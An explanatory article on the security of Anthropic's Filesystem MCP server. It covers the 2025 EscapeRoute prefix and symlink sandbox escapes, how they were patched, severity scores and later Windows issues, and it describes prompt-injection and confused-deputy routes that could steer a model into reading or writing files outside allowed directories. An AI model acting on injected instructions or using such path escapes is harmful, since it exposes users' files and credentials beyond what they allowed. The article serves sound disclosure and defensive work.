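# The Filesystem MCP server and its sandbox-escape vulnerabilities

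## What is the Filesystem MCP server, and how does it limit what a model can touch?

The Filesystem MCP server is a small open-source program that lets a language model read, write, edit, move and search files on a user's computer, but only inside directories that the user or the user's application has named. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, first published it on 21 November 2024 on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. In July 2025 the security firm Cymulate disclosed two flaws, together called EscapeRoute, that let requests reach files outside those directories.

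MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, an open standard that AI applications use to connect to external tools and data sources. David Soria Parra pitched the idea to Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders*, an anniversary post reprinted in Releasebot's *Model Context Protocol Release Notes* (2026). Anthropic released the protocol on 25 November 2024, four days after the Filesystem server appeared on npm. In December 2025, MCP moved to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. By November 2026, developers had downloaded its software kits more than 5 billion times.

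A language model only produces text, so it needs other programs to open a file. With MCP, the model makes a request through a tool call, a message that names a tool and fills in its arguments. An MCP client, which is part of the AI application, connects to an MCP server and passes on the request. The server is a program that offers tools, such as "read this file" or "search this database", and it often runs on the user's own machine. One application can run several clients at once (Model Context Protocol, 2025, architecture chapter), so a user can connect a file server, a calendar and a code repository to the same conversation.

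### One request, from the model to the disk and back

Suppose that Ana uses Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, has given the Filesystem server access to her Desktop folder, and types "read notes.txt".

Claude Desktop launched the server as a separate process when it started, and the two programs exchange messages over the standard input and output streams that every process has. The client has already fetched the server's list of tools and given it to the model, so the model has before it Ana's message and a description of a tool named `read_text_file`, which takes a path. The model outputs a tool call. At this point nothing has touched the disk. Claude Desktop shows Ana the proposed action, and if she approves it the client sends the server a message of roughly this form:

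```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "read_text_file",
            "arguments": {"path": "/Users/ana/Desktop/notes.txt"}}}
```

The server then passes the path to a function called `validatePath`, according to a copy of its source code from early 2026 hosted by the tool directory Glama. If the function rejects the path, the call ends in an error. If it accepts the path, the server opens the file with an ordinary file-reading call and returns the text to the client. The client adds the text to the conversation, and the model uses it to answer Ana. If the model doesn't have the path to notes.txt, it can call the search tool first.

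The client handles the approval step. The server has no such step and carries out any well-formed call whose path passes the check, regardless of why the model sent it. Ana may have asked for the file, or the model may have read a document with hidden instructions that steered it into an action she did not ask for (prompt injection).

The server offers fourteen tools:

| Kind | Tools |
|---|---|
| Read | `read_text_file`, `read_media_file`, `read_multiple_files`, and `read_file`, an older name now deprecated |
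| Write | `write_file`, `create_directory` |
| Edit | `edit_file` |
| Move | `move_file` |
| List | `list_directory`, `list_directory_with_sizes`, `directory_tree`, `list_allowed_directories` |
| Search | `search_files` |
| Metadata | `get_file_info` |

Each tool has hints for the client. The server's README, reproduced in Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, marks the reading, listing and searching tools as read-only, and `write_file` and `edit_file` as possibly destructive, since `write_file` overwrites existing files without warning. A client can use these hints to handle reads and overwrites differently, but the hints do not restrict the server.

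None of the server's tools can run a program, create a symlink, or delete a file, although the README's feature list mentions deleting directories. A symlink, or symbolic link, is a file system entry that redirects whoever opens it to another file or directory, which may be elsewhere on the disk. If an allowed directory contains a symlink that points outside it, the user, another program, or another tool that the same model can call must have put it there. An attack that needs such a symlink therefore can't create it with this server's tools alone.

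### Allowed directories

An allowed directory is one in which the user or client has permitted the server to work, subdirectories included. In Claude Desktop the user sets the list in a configuration file. For Ana it might look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "filesystem": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem",
               "/Users/ana/Desktop", "/Users/ana/Projects"]
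    }
  }
}
```

The command `npx` fetches an npm package if necessary and runs it. The flag `-y` confirms the installation in advance. Each argument after the package name specifies an allowed directory. When the server starts, it turns each argument into an absolute path and follows any symlinks in it, so that it compares later requests with the directory's real location, or canonical path. If an argument refers to something that does not exist or is not a directory, the server stops.

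The sample in the June 2026 version of the official Model Context Protocol setup guide has the same form and doesn't specify a package version. The project's examples page now advises users to specify an exact version and update it when a security fix comes out.

### Roots, and their retirement

A client can replace the directory list from the configuration file by using an MCP feature called Roots. Roots are the directories relevant to the current work, such as the project folder open in a code editor. If the client supports Roots, the Filesystem server requests them after connecting, and any valid directories it receives replace the whole list. When the client later reports a change, the server fetches the new Roots and replaces the list again, without a restart. If it receives no valid directories, it keeps the existing list.

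A user who allowed one folder in the configuration and then opens another project may find that the model can access the second folder but not the first. The code does not require the client's new list of folders to be narrower than the old one. Letting the client set the list is more flexible, which is why the README recommends it over the configuration file, but it also means that the client decides how tightly the model is limited.

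The protocol's maintainers deprecated Roots in the version of MCP dated 28 July 2026. In their release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), they promised that Roots would keep working for at least twelve months and told developers of new software not to adopt them. The specification site carries the same notice. According to the registry of retired features, Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), Roots may be removed only in a revision released on or after 28 July 2027. The maintainers plan revisions for every March and September, so Roots should survive the one due on 30 March 2027 and could disappear that September.

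Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, which proposed the change, cites low adoption, vague meaning and more explicit alternatives. The complaint about meaning is fair. The November 2025 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2025), says that Roots "define the boundaries of where servers can operate". The current text calls them "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism" and says the protocol does not force a server to stay inside them. The Filesystem server had meanwhile based its access control on Roots.

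Instead of using Roots, developers are to pass directories through tool parameters, resource URIs (addresses that identify a file or other data) or server configuration. The model itself fills in the tool parameters, so a directory passed this way can specify where the server works but cannot confine the model. For the Filesystem server, the natural replacement is the directory list in the configuration file, which was there from the start.

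Under the new version of the protocol, a server can no longer initiate requests to a client, according to the Python documentation on the Model Context Protocol site. The Filesystem code of early 2026 fetches Roots with such a request, after an opening handshake that the new version also removes, so fetching Roots works only on connections that use an older version.

### A path check, not an operating-system sandbox

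The server enforces the list of allowed directories in the same place, however it receives the list. Each tool that takes a path first calls `validatePath`, the path check, which is the server's own code for deciding whether a requested file lies inside an allowed directory. After this check, the tool reads, renames or creates files with the same ordinary calls any program makes.

The operating system does not enforce the server's list of allowed directories. The setup guide on the Model Context Protocol site states that the server runs with the user's account permissions and "can perform any file operations you can perform manually". If Ana's list includes her Desktop folder but not her password files, the operating system will normally still let the server process open those files. Only a function inside the server checks requests against the list, so if it wrongly approves one, no other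 check blocks access. Both of the 2025 flaws were errors of this kind, and GitLab's advisory for CVE-2025-53110, one of the two, lists version 2025.7.1 as the fix.

An operating-system sandbox, by contrast, is a set of limits on a process that the operating system enforces. The system refuses a request for a forbidden file even if the program has a bug or an attacker has taken it over. The README describes one way to get something close to this. The user can run the server in Docker, which packages a program in a container with its own view of the file system, and mount only chosen directories there, read-only if desired. A path that slips past the server's check then leads to a file system that holds little besides what the user mounted. Docker is optional, though, and the official guide, where a new user is likely to start, has Claude Desktop run the server directly.

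People often call the server sandboxed. The directory SkillsIndex describes it as "Sandboxed by default", and the program sends clients the name `secure-filesystem-server`. An unofficial guide, modelcontextprotocol.info's *Connect to local MCP servers*, more accurately calls a list of permitted paths "an implementation agreement, not an operating-system sandbox". The official sample configuration gives the server access to Desktop and Downloads, but the guide recommends starting with a single, newly created practice directory instead of those folders or the whole home directory.

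### How many people use it

The Filesystem server is unusually prominent for a demonstration program. The official setup guide uses it as the worked example, so it is probably the first MCP server many people install. The April 2026 README of the official Model Context Protocol repository lists seven reference servers that the maintainers still keep up and thirteen that they have archived, including the ones for GitHub, Slack and Google Drive. Filesystem is one of the seven, and still was in December 2026, though the maintainers describe all seven as educational examples, not production-ready software. Anthropic also offers it to Claude users as a ready-made extension. Anthropic's July 2026 listing, *Filesystem* (2026), names version 2026.7.4 of the same package.

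Download figures show fast growth, but they differ widely from one index to the next. In early April 2026 the package index Ecosyste.ms' *@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem* showed 1,837,274 npm downloads in the preceding month. The security company Snyk, in Snyk's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem vulnerabilities*, gives 101,554 a week. A newer figure, from around June 2026, is the 302,833 a week in DepScope's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem*. Put in order of date and converted to months, the numbers look less contradictory:

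| Approximate date | Index | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Ecosyste.ms | 201,434 |
| November 2025 | Snyk | 440,000 (converted from a weekly average) |
| Late January 2026 | Ecosyste.ms | 537,825 |
| February 2026 | Ecosyste.ms | 746,993 |
| March 2026 | Ecosyste.ms | 871,929 |
| Early April 2026 | Ecosyste.ms | 1,837,274 |
| June 2026 | DepScope | 1.31 million (converted from a weekly count) |

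Snyk's number is a twelve-month moving average that excludes weekends, so it lags behind the current rate when downloads are growing. It also seems to be old. The latest version Snyk lists is from 21 August 2025, and Snyk describes it as three months old, so the data probably come from about November 2025. Age and averaging together account for most of the gap, but not for the doubling between March and April 2026 or the lower figure in June. The indexes include no explanation for these changes. Either a burst of automated downloads or a short-lived wave of new users would produce that pattern.

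None of these figures is a count of users. npm's 2014 post *numeric precision matters* explains that the registry counts every time it delivers a package file, including to automated build servers, mirrors that copy the whole registry, and robots that download every package for analysis. A build system that starts from a fresh virtual machine each time may add a download with every run. But someone who starts the server every morning from a copy already on their machine usually adds nothing after the first day, and someone who uses the Docker image may never appear in the npm count.

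GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark projects they like, are no better a guide because they count for the whole repository, which contains all seven reference servers. Enterprise DNA recorded 92,101 stars for that repository on 19 November 2026.

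## How did the 2025 escapes work, and did the repair hold?

Before July 2025, the path check had two flaws, each with its own CVE (a public identifier for a known software vulnerability). CVE-2025-53110, the prefix flaw, exposed files next to an allowed directory if their paths began with the same text as the directory's path. CVE-2025-53109, the symlink flaw, exposed any file that the server's user account could open if a symlink to it was in the right place. Elad Beber printed the old `validatePath` function in full in *EscapeRoute*, Cymulate's account of the discovery, so readers can trace a request through it line by line.

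### The prefix flaw

Suppose that Ana, now on a Linux computer, has allowed the directory `/tmp/work`. The old function first made the requested path absolute and resolved relative parts such as "..". A request for `/tmp/work/../other/notes.txt` became `/tmp/other/notes.txt`, so a request could not use ".." to leave the allowed directory. The function then tested whether the result began with the text `/tmp/work`, using JavaScript's `startsWith`, which compares characters without regard to directory structure.

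The old function approved both `/tmp/work/notes.txt` and `/tmp/work_private/keys.txt` because both paths begin with `/tmp/work`, even though the second file is in a different directory that Ana never allowed.

The correct test accepts a path only if it equals an allowed directory or begins with that directory followed by a separator (a slash on Linux and macOS). If `/tmp/work` is allowed, `/tmp/work/notes.txt` passes, but `/tmp/work_private/keys.txt` fails because `/tmp/work` is followed by an underscore instead of a slash.

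| Requested path | Old test: begins with `/tmp/work` | Correct test: equals `/tmp/work` or begins with `/tmp/work/` |
|---|---|---|
| `/tmp/work` | approved | approved |
| `/tmp/work/notes.txt` | approved | approved |
| `/tmp/work_private/keys.txt` | approved | refused |
| `/tmp/work.zip` | approved | refused |
| `/tmp/other/notes.txt` | refused | refused |

Even the correct test needs an exception when the allowed directory is the root of the disk, `/`, because adding a separator gives `//`, and no tidied path begins with that. Another project's code on Glama, which has a function with the same name as the one in the repaired server, therefore treats the root and Windows drives such as `C:\` as special cases.

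The prefix flaw exposed only paths that began with the path of an allowed directory. With `/tmp/work` allowed, it exposed `/tmp/work_private` and `/tmp/workshop` but nothing in `/home/ana`. The risk depended on how people named their files and folders, and many people keep a `Projects-archive` or a `Projects.zip` beside `Projects`. Using the flaw took no skill. Beber asked Claude to list the allowed directories and then to list a neighbouring one whose name continued with `_sensitive_credentials`, and the server returned its contents. A user could have done the same by accident by asking for the wrong folder.

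### The symlink flaw

Comparing the text of paths cannot show where a symlink leads. If `/tmp/work/report` is a symlink to `/home/ana/taxes.txt`, its path still appears to be inside an allowed directory. The old function had a second check for this case, which resolved the requested path to its canonical path and compared that with the allowed directories. The check correctly detected targets outside them, but the surrounding code discarded the result.

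The trouble came from files that do not exist yet. The `write_file` tool has to be able to create a new file, and a new file has no canonical path, so the attempt to resolve one ends in an error. The programmers provided for this with a pair of blocks that most programming languages have: the program tries some steps, and if any of them signals an error, it jumps to a handler. In outline, the second half of `validatePath` worked like this:

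```
try:
    target = canonical path of the requested path
    if target is outside the allowed directories:
        signal the error "access denied"
    approve target
on any error:
    folder = canonical path of the folder holding the requested path
    if folder is outside the allowed directories:
        refuse
    approve the requested path as written
```

For a new file the handler is sensible. The file itself cannot be checked, so the function checks the folder that will hold it. Ana's symlink took the following course:

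1. The path `/tmp/work/report` passed the text comparison, as it should.
2. The function resolved the symlink, found `/home/ana/taxes.txt`, saw that this was outside `/tmp/work` and signalled "access denied".
3. That signal was itself an error, raised inside the "try" block, so the program jumped to the handler for new files.
4. The handler looked at the folder holding the symlink, `/tmp/work`, which was allowed, and approved the request.
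5. The function returned the symlink's own path. The tool opened it, and the operating system followed the symlink to Ana's taxes.

The handler caught every error without checking its type, so it treated "forbidden" the same as "does not exist". It should have ended the request for the first and moved on to another check only for the second. The same mistake occurs a few lines later, where another handler catches the error for a folder outside the allowed directories and replaces it with a message that the folder does not exist. This did little harm, because the request is refused either way and the user only sees a wrong explanation.

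In Beber's demonstration, the symlink sat in a look-alike directory beside the allowed one, so the request used both flaws. Beber notes that a symlink directly inside the allowed directory also works. None of the five steps above depends on the faulty text comparison, so a request for `/tmp/work/report` would still have gone through if the maintainers had repaired only the prefix flaw.

Beber also describes creating the look-alike directory as a use of the prefix flaw. The printed code does not support this, at least if the server is to create the directory. A request to create `/tmp/work_copy` passes the text comparison, but the directory does not exist yet, so the handler checks its parent folder, `/tmp`. That path does not begin with `/tmp/work`, so the function refuses the request. The tool for making directories also uses the path check, as the later code in Glama's *Create Directory*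 shows. In the demonstration, a second user of the same computer, with few privileges, made both the directory and the symlink without going through the server.

So an attacker who could only send tool calls needed something already on the disk, either a neighbouring path with a suitable name or a symlink. Ordinary folders do sometimes contain symlinks. Downloading someone else's Git repository can bring one in, and the command `npm link` adds one to a developer's project that points to a package elsewhere on the disk. Where a suitable symlink existed, the flaw gave write access as well as read access, and Beber used the write access to run a program of the attacker's choice.

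Beber reports that during the tests Claude compared the look-alike directory with the server's list of allowed directories, noticed that it was missing, and remarked that this might be a "security vulnerability". Beber takes the remark as a sign of how serious the flaw was, but it is better evidence that the server's check was visibly inconsistent with its list. Claude's comparison was no safeguard, because it came after the server had already opened the directory.

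### From report to patch

Beber found both flaws on 30 March 2025 and reported them to Anthropic the same day. Anthropic acknowledged the report on 1 May and released the patch on 1 July, the day the advisories appeared. The process took 93 days, close to the 90 that security researchers often allow before they publish. Beber thanked Anthropic for a fast and professional response, though 32 days is a long wait for an acknowledgement.

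The official records differ on which version contains the repair. The server had two series of version numbers, an old one that ran from 0.1.0 to 0.6 and a newer one based on dates. In the old series, GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists versions before 0.6.3 as vulnerable to the symlink flaw, while OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists 0.6.4 as the fixed version. For the prefix flaw, NVD's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail*, the US government's record, also gives 0.6.4. The maintainers' advisory, Model Context Protocol's *Path validation bypass via colliding path prefix* (2025), gives 0.6.3 in one field and 0.6.4 in the text below it.

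That advisory also makes a worse error by listing only the date-numbered versions before 2025.3.28 as affected. A version from 28 March could hardly contain the repair for a flaw that Beber reported on 30 March, but anyone running it would have concluded from the advisory that they were safe. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) gives the right range, from 2025.1.14 up to but not including 2025.7.1. All the records list 2025.7.1 (sometimes written 2025.7.01) as a fixed version, so it was simplest for users to install that version or a later one and ignore the old series.

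### The repair

The maintainers repaired the flaws in two commits, or recorded changes to the code. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) links the prefix flaw to commit cc99bda, and GitLab's entry for the symlink flaw links to commit d00c60d. The first commit, which the security company Miggo analysed, replaced the bare `startsWith` test with a function, `isPathWithinAllowedDirectories`, that requires the separator after the directory's name.

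The fix for the symlink flaw is to pass only "no such file" errors to the handler for new files and end the request on any other error. The comparison of canonical paths then works as intended. A community-maintained variant of the server on Glama, built on version 2026.7.10 of the official one, inherits the path check. According to its README, the check now rejects symlinks to targets outside the allowed directories.

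Even with the errors sorted properly, the function still approves a symlink that points to a file that does not exist yet. Resolving the symlink produces a genuine "no such file" error, so the handler checks the folder that holds the symlink and the path passes. An ordinary write would then follow the symlink and create the file outside the allowed directory. Beber's demonstration of running a program seems to have used this kind of symlink, since it created a new startup file through a symlink. The path check alone cannot easily catch this case, so the code that writes the file has to prevent it.

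The commit that Miggo analysed also changed that code, mainly because of a check-then-use race, a different weakness that Beber's post does not discuss. In this kind of race, someone changes a file after a program checks it but before the program opens it.

Such a gap exists because a path is only a name for a file. When the server checks `/tmp/work/draft.txt`, the operating system looks up that name. When the server opens the file a moment later, the operating system looks up the name again. If another program has replaced `draft.txt` with a symlink in the meantime, the server writes to a file it never checked. Canonical paths do not help, because a canonical path is also a name. The gap may last less than a thousandth of a second, but a hostile program can try repeatedly. The program must already be running on the computer, with permission to change files in the allowed directory, which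 makes the race harder to exploit than either EscapeRoute flaw.

The server's newer writing code, which Glama's *Write File* reproduces, uses two steps to avoid writing through symlinks. It first tries to create the file in a mode that fails if anything already has that name, even a symlink to a file that does not exist yet. If the name is taken, the server writes the text to a temporary file in the same folder, with 32 random characters in its name so that nobody can create a symlink with that name in advance. It then renames the temporary file to the requested name, which replaces whatever had that name. If that was a symlink, the file it pointed to is unchanged.

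This method puts a new file under the old name at each overwrite, so permissions and other details attached to the old file can be lost, and programs that had the old file open stay connected to it instead of the new one. The variant on Glama exists largely to avoid this. It opens the existing file, telling the operating system to refuse if the name is a symlink, and then writes through the open connection, called a file handle, which stays attached to the file even if the name later changes. But an interrupted write can leave an incomplete file, because the old contents are already gone.

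Both methods protect only the last name in a path. The operating system looks up the folders above it by name again at every step. The changes Miggo describes also apply only to writing files, so tools that read files or make directories still check a path and then use it by name.

### What was still open in late 2026

The repaired check still compares paths as text, and Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* explains why that is difficult. The same location can be written in several ways, and simple comparisons fail on encoded characters, accented letters stored in different forms, and separators that vary between operating systems. Windows is the hardest case because it has drive letters, network paths that start with two backslashes, and older naming features that few programmers think about.

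Some of the resulting bugs prevent the server from opening files that it should open, but they do not allow escapes from the sandbox. The new comparison function could strip one of the two leading backslashes from a network path, turning it into a path on the local drive. Users with shared network folders then could not reach files they had allowed. Christian Sidak proposed a fix, and another contributor pointed to three other places where the server damaged such paths.

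The more worrying reports are about paths that the server wrongly approves. AgentKit Works' *Why does the official MCP filesystem server keep breaking on Windows?* lists four Windows-specific issues that were open on the project's GitHub in November 2026, none with a finished fix. AgentKit Works sells add-ons for AI agents and uses the page to promote its free debugging kit, so it is not a neutral source. Issues 5180 and 5185 are failures to handle legitimate paths, while 5260 and 5375 affect security.

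Issue 5260 is a gap that an earlier repair only partly closed, so a request can still leave the allowed directory under certain conditions. AgentKit Works calls it a "parent-directory swap", which sounds like a race over one of the folders higher up in a path, an attack that requires a hostile program on the computer. But elsewhere on the same page, AgentKit Works describes a specially written path, which would need no race, only a tool call.

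Issue 5375, filed that November, involves alternate data streams, a Windows feature that lets one file hold several separately named sets of data. The path check accepts names that refer to these streams, although its programmers planned only for plain file names. A stream belongs to its file, so this does not by itself let a request reach another directory, and it looks less serious than either of the 2025 flaws. AgentKit Works still advises Windows users to allow as few directories as possible and not to treat the path check as a firm security boundary.

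## How dangerous were the flaws, and whose job was it to prevent them?

In the usual setup, the Filesystem server accepts requests only from the AI application that launched it. To exploit either flaw, an attacker therefore had to influence the model's tool calls, either by typing the requests or through prompt injection. Neither flaw let a stranger connect to a user's computer over the internet and take files.

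Beber's demonstrations used typed requests. These gain an attacker very little on a personal laptop, because anyone who can type into the owner's copy of Claude can usually open the owner's files directly. They matter when the person typing has fewer permissions than the server, for example when a company runs one assistant under an account with broad access and lets every employee use it.

For an ordinary user, prompt injection is the more worrying route. The software company Red Hat describes such an attack on an assistant with access to the code-hosting site GitHub. The attacker posts a public bug report containing instructions for the model. When a developer asks the assistant to check the open reports, it follows those instructions, collects data from the developer's private repository and publishes it. The attack needs no bug in the server. Instructions in a document or web page could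 direct calls to the Filesystem server in the same way, and even a perfect path check would leave everything in the allowed directories exposed. The 2025 flaws also exposed files outside those directories.

An attacker could in principle exploit the symlink flaw without an account on the computer, by putting both the necessary symlink and the hidden instructions in a code repository that the user downloads. Beber did not demonstrate this attack. Claude Desktop's approval step would have been a weak defence against it, because the request would show an ordinary-looking path inside an allowed directory.

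The flaws mattered least to users whose model also had a tool for running commands, because the model could already use that tool to open any file the user could.

### A confused deputy

In Beber's demonstration of the symlink flaw, a low-privileged attacker's symlink pointed to `/etc/sudoers`, the file that determines who may run commands as an administrator. The attacker could not read the file directly, but the Filesystem server was running for a more privileged user. When the attacker asked Claude for the file's contents, the server followed the symlink and returned them.

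Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It holds one person's authority, and someone else tricks it into using that authority on their behalf. The operating system cannot detect the trick because it checks only which account the server runs under, not who asked for the file or why. Prompt injection allows the same trick from further away. The writer of a web page, who has no rights on Ana's computer, can include instructions that the server acts on with all of Ana's rights.

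The protocol's security guidance, Model Context Protocol (2025), also covers the confused deputy problem, but in a narrower sense, for proxy servers that stand between an AI application and another service. The Filesystem server can become a confused deputy without a proxy.

### Could an attacker take over the whole computer?

Operating systems use ordinary files to list the programs that start at login, the tasks that run on a schedule and the code libraries that other programs load. Anyone who can write to one of these files can get a program of their choice to run later. Beber did this on a Mac by having Claude write a startup file through a symlink. At the next login, the Mac opened Calculator, a harmless stand-in for malicious software.

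Beber goes further in the summary, claiming that the symlink flaw "lets unprivileged users fully compromise the system". The demonstrations support this only for a server that runs with administrator rights. The server can write only where its own account can. The Calculator file went into the user's own startup folder, so the program ran with that user's rights. The `/etc/sudoers` demonstration reached a system file, but on a Mac normally only root, the administrator account with full rights, can read that file, so the server must have had root's rights or something close to them.

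When set up as the official guide describes, Claude Desktop starts the server under the user's own account. Beber writes that people often run AI tools with elevated privileges for convenience, but gives no figures. Without those privileges, an attacker would get only that user's account, which is still serious because it holds documents, saved logins and keys to other systems. Taking over the rest of the computer would require another step, such as tricking the user into typing an administrator password.

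### Four scores for one flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a set of ratings into a severity score from 0 to 10. GitHub, which issued both CVEs, gave each flaw 7.3, or "high". In a post that the security company Intruder reproduces, Beber also gave the prefix flaw 7.3 but gave the symlink flaw 8.4. The symlink flaw's record at Tenable (2025), another security company, also lists a score of 9.1, or "critical", under the older CVSS version 3.1.

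GitHub's score comes from eleven ratings, which stand in the CVE record of the symlink flaw:

| Component | Rating | What it means here |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker can be far away, for example the writer of a web page |
| Attack complexity | Low | The attacker has no special defences to overcome |
| Attack requirements | Present | Something must already be in place, such as a symlink |
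| Privileges required | None | The attacker needs no account |
| User interaction | Passive | The user only does something ordinary, such as asking about a document |
| Vulnerable system: confidentiality | None | No data leaks from the flawed system |
| Vulnerable system: integrity | None | The attacker changes nothing on it |
| Vulnerable system: availability | High | The attacker can make it unusable |
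| Subsequent systems: confidentiality, integrity, availability | High for all three | Other systems suffer serious harm of every kind |

GitHub's ratings for the vulnerable system are odd because they record no loss of confidentiality or integrity, even though both flaws expose files and let an attacker change them. GitHub may have counted only the server program as the vulnerable system and treated the rest of the computer, including its files, as "subsequent". That would explain the two "None" ratings, but not the high rating for loss of availability, because Beber describes no way to crash the server or block its use.

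Tenable's score of 9.1 is based on the opposite view, that an attack causes a high loss of confidentiality and integrity but no loss of availability. This fits the demonstrations better. But Tenable also assumed that the attack is easy and requires nothing from the user, although someone normally has to start the server and give the model a task. The security company Fluid Attacks also used CVSS version 3.1 and rated the attack as difficult, dependent on the user and low in impact. Those ratings give a base score of 4.2 under the standard formula.

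Scores for the symlink flaw range from 4.2 to 9.1, and the raters disagree more about the setting than about the code. A high score makes sense for a shared assistant with a powerful account, and a middling one for Ana's laptop. GitHub gave both flaws the same rating, even though the prefix flaw reached only neighbouring paths with matching names. The US government's vulnerability database has not provided a neutral score for either flaw, because its analysts have put both entries aside and marked them "Deferred".

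### Did anyone use the flaws?

There is no public record of an attack that used either flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) entered "none" under exploitation for both on 2 July 2025. According to the CVE record for the symlink flaw, CISA made that assessment at 14:50 UTC, twenty minutes after the record appeared, so it doesn't cover later attacks. CISA also rated the technical impact as "partial", which fits a server running in an ordinary account better than Beber's description of full compromise does.

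In May 2026, the tracking service OpenCVE showed that the symlink flaw was not on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. OpenCVE's entry for the prefix flaw shows the same. In June 2026, another tracker, Watchstack, had eight CVEs for the official reference servers, and none was on CISA's list.

A forecasting system called EPSS estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. On 22 October 2026 its estimate for the symlink flaw was 0.77%, higher than for about 55% of the flaws it covers. The estimates for most flaws are close to zero, so this ranking doesn't indicate a high risk.

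In 2025 the security company GreyNoise set up decoy MCP servers to look for attackers, and found no attacks aimed at the decoys. But such decoys only detect connections from outside, and the Filesystem server usually runs on a user's own machine with no internet connection of its own. The decoys would therefore miss an attack made through a poisoned document.

Such an attack would also be hard to notice on the victim's computer, because it would look like the user's own application opening the user's own files. The lack of known cases makes widespread attacks unlikely, but it is weak evidence against a few unnoticed ones. Beber reports that many users installed the fixed version soon after its release, but again gives no figures.

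### Claude as a safeguard

Claude remarked that its access to the look-alike directory might be a "security vulnerability", but it is unclear whether a model would catch such failures unprompted. By Beber's account, Claude recognised the problem "once prompted to reflect on its own permissions". Few real users would ask it to do that, and an attacker who writes hidden instructions would not.

It was also a single observation, and Beber does not report how often Claude noticed the discrepancy. In the other demonstrations, Claude returned the contents of `/etc/sudoers` and wrote the startup file, and Beber mentions no refusal. Even a careful model would have had little evidence of a problem if the symlink lay inside the allowed directory, because comparing the path with the list would show nothing wrong.

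Beber's anecdote shows that Claude could recognise the mismatch when someone directed its attention to it, but it is not enough to estimate how much protection a model gives. A useful test would run many attacks with hidden instructions and no hint about permissions, and count how often the model stopped before making the call.

### Educational example or security product?

The server's maintainers now say it was never meant to be relied on this heavily. In the April 2026 README, they call the reference servers educational examples and warn that developers must add their own safeguards. But the same README describes the Filesystem server as "Secure file operations with configurable access controls" and includes a sample configuration for running it in Claude Desktop.

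A copy of the Model Context Protocol README from late December 2024 already has the label "secure file operations" but not the later warning about production use. Its only similar caution is that community-written servers are "untested" and used at the reader's own risk. A reader could fairly conclude that the official servers were safer.

The security policy changed too, and saved copies give rough dates:

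- By January 2025, in Anthropic's *Security Policy*, the company stated that it maintained the servers, called security its top priority and invited researchers to report flaws. Anthropic's policy was much the same in a copy from November 2025.
- By mid-February 2026, Anthropic had added that the servers were not production-ready and that it paid no rewards for flaws in them. It still accepted reports.
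- By 28 February 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for the repository stated that it was "**not** eligible for security vulnerability reporting".

Part of this looks like routine administration. MCP had recently moved to its new foundation, and localden's *Update SECURITY.md to use GitHub Security Advisories* made a similar change in another MCP repository. It removed the statement that Anthropic maintained the code and sent reports through GitHub instead. But that repository still accepted reports, so excluding the reference servers altogether was a separate decision.

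The best argument for the maintainers is that promising security they could not provide would be worse than promising none. They give away sample code without knowing whether someone will run it on a spare laptop or as root on a company server. A path check written in JavaScript is a poor substitute for limits enforced by the operating system, and telling people so is better than continuing to patch it and letting them believe otherwise. Model Context Protocol's project-wide policy of July 2026 follows this reasoning and makes whoever deploys a local server with reduced privileges responsible for isolating it.

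Keeping a model inside chosen directories is the main thing this server adds to plain file access. The maintainers advertised that limit, and both flaws belong to long-known classes listed in the public catalogue of software weaknesses. The people who rely on the limit are often not developers. The official setup guide tells beginners: "Only grant access to directories you're comfortable with Claude reading and modifying." That advice is sensible only if the server enforces the list. Before July 2025, someone who followed it exactly was still exposed and had no practical way to find out.

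The second argument is stronger for the 2025 flaws, because a disclaimer from 2026 doesn't change who was responsible before then. Beber reported the flaws under a policy that invited such reports, and the maintainers accepted responsibility by repairing the server, publishing advisories and thanking Beber by name.

The disclaimer matters more for the next flaw. It shifts work to the companies that offer the server to users, including Anthropic, which has a Filesystem extension. On the extension's page, Anthropic (2026) advises users to install only connectors from developers they trust, and adds that it does not control which tools those developers provide. This caution is reasonable for a stranger's software, but less convincing for a package that Anthropic first published.

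The 2026 policy provides a private channel for reporting flaws in MCP's software kits but none for the Filesystem server. Beber was able to warn the maintainers three months before EscapeRoute became public, but a researcher who finds another escape now has no stated way to do the same. The Windows reports from November 2026 are in the public issue list, where attackers can read them before a fix exists.

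## Do other agent tools share these flaws, and what contains them?

The Git server is another of the seven reference servers that MCP's maintainers still maintain. Git is a program that records the history of a project's files, and a repository is a project folder together with that history. Through the Git server, a model can look at changes, record new versions and switch between old ones. Users set `--repository` to the one repository the model may work in, much as Ana's configuration file lists her allowed directories.

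Until December 2025 that setting restricted nothing. Each tool call contains its own path to a repository, and the server used that path without comparing it with the configured one. A model could therefore work in any repository that the server's user account could open. The Filesystem server at least had a path check, though a faulty one. The security company Cyata noticed the gap while reading the source code, and Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws:

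| CVE | Flaw | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68145 | The server did not enforce the configured repository | Version 2025.12.18 compares canonical paths |
| CVE-2025-68143 | The `git_init` tool could turn any folder into a repository | Version 2025.9.25 removes the tool |
| CVE-2025-68144 | The `git_diff` tool passed text to Git unchecked, so the text could include an option that overwrites a file | Fixed by version 2025.12.18 |

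A manipulated model could combine the first two flaws by turning a folder of login keys into a repository and then reading the keys with the server's ordinary history tools. The keys would then be in the model's conversation, but Cyata notes that the attacker would still need some other way to get them out.

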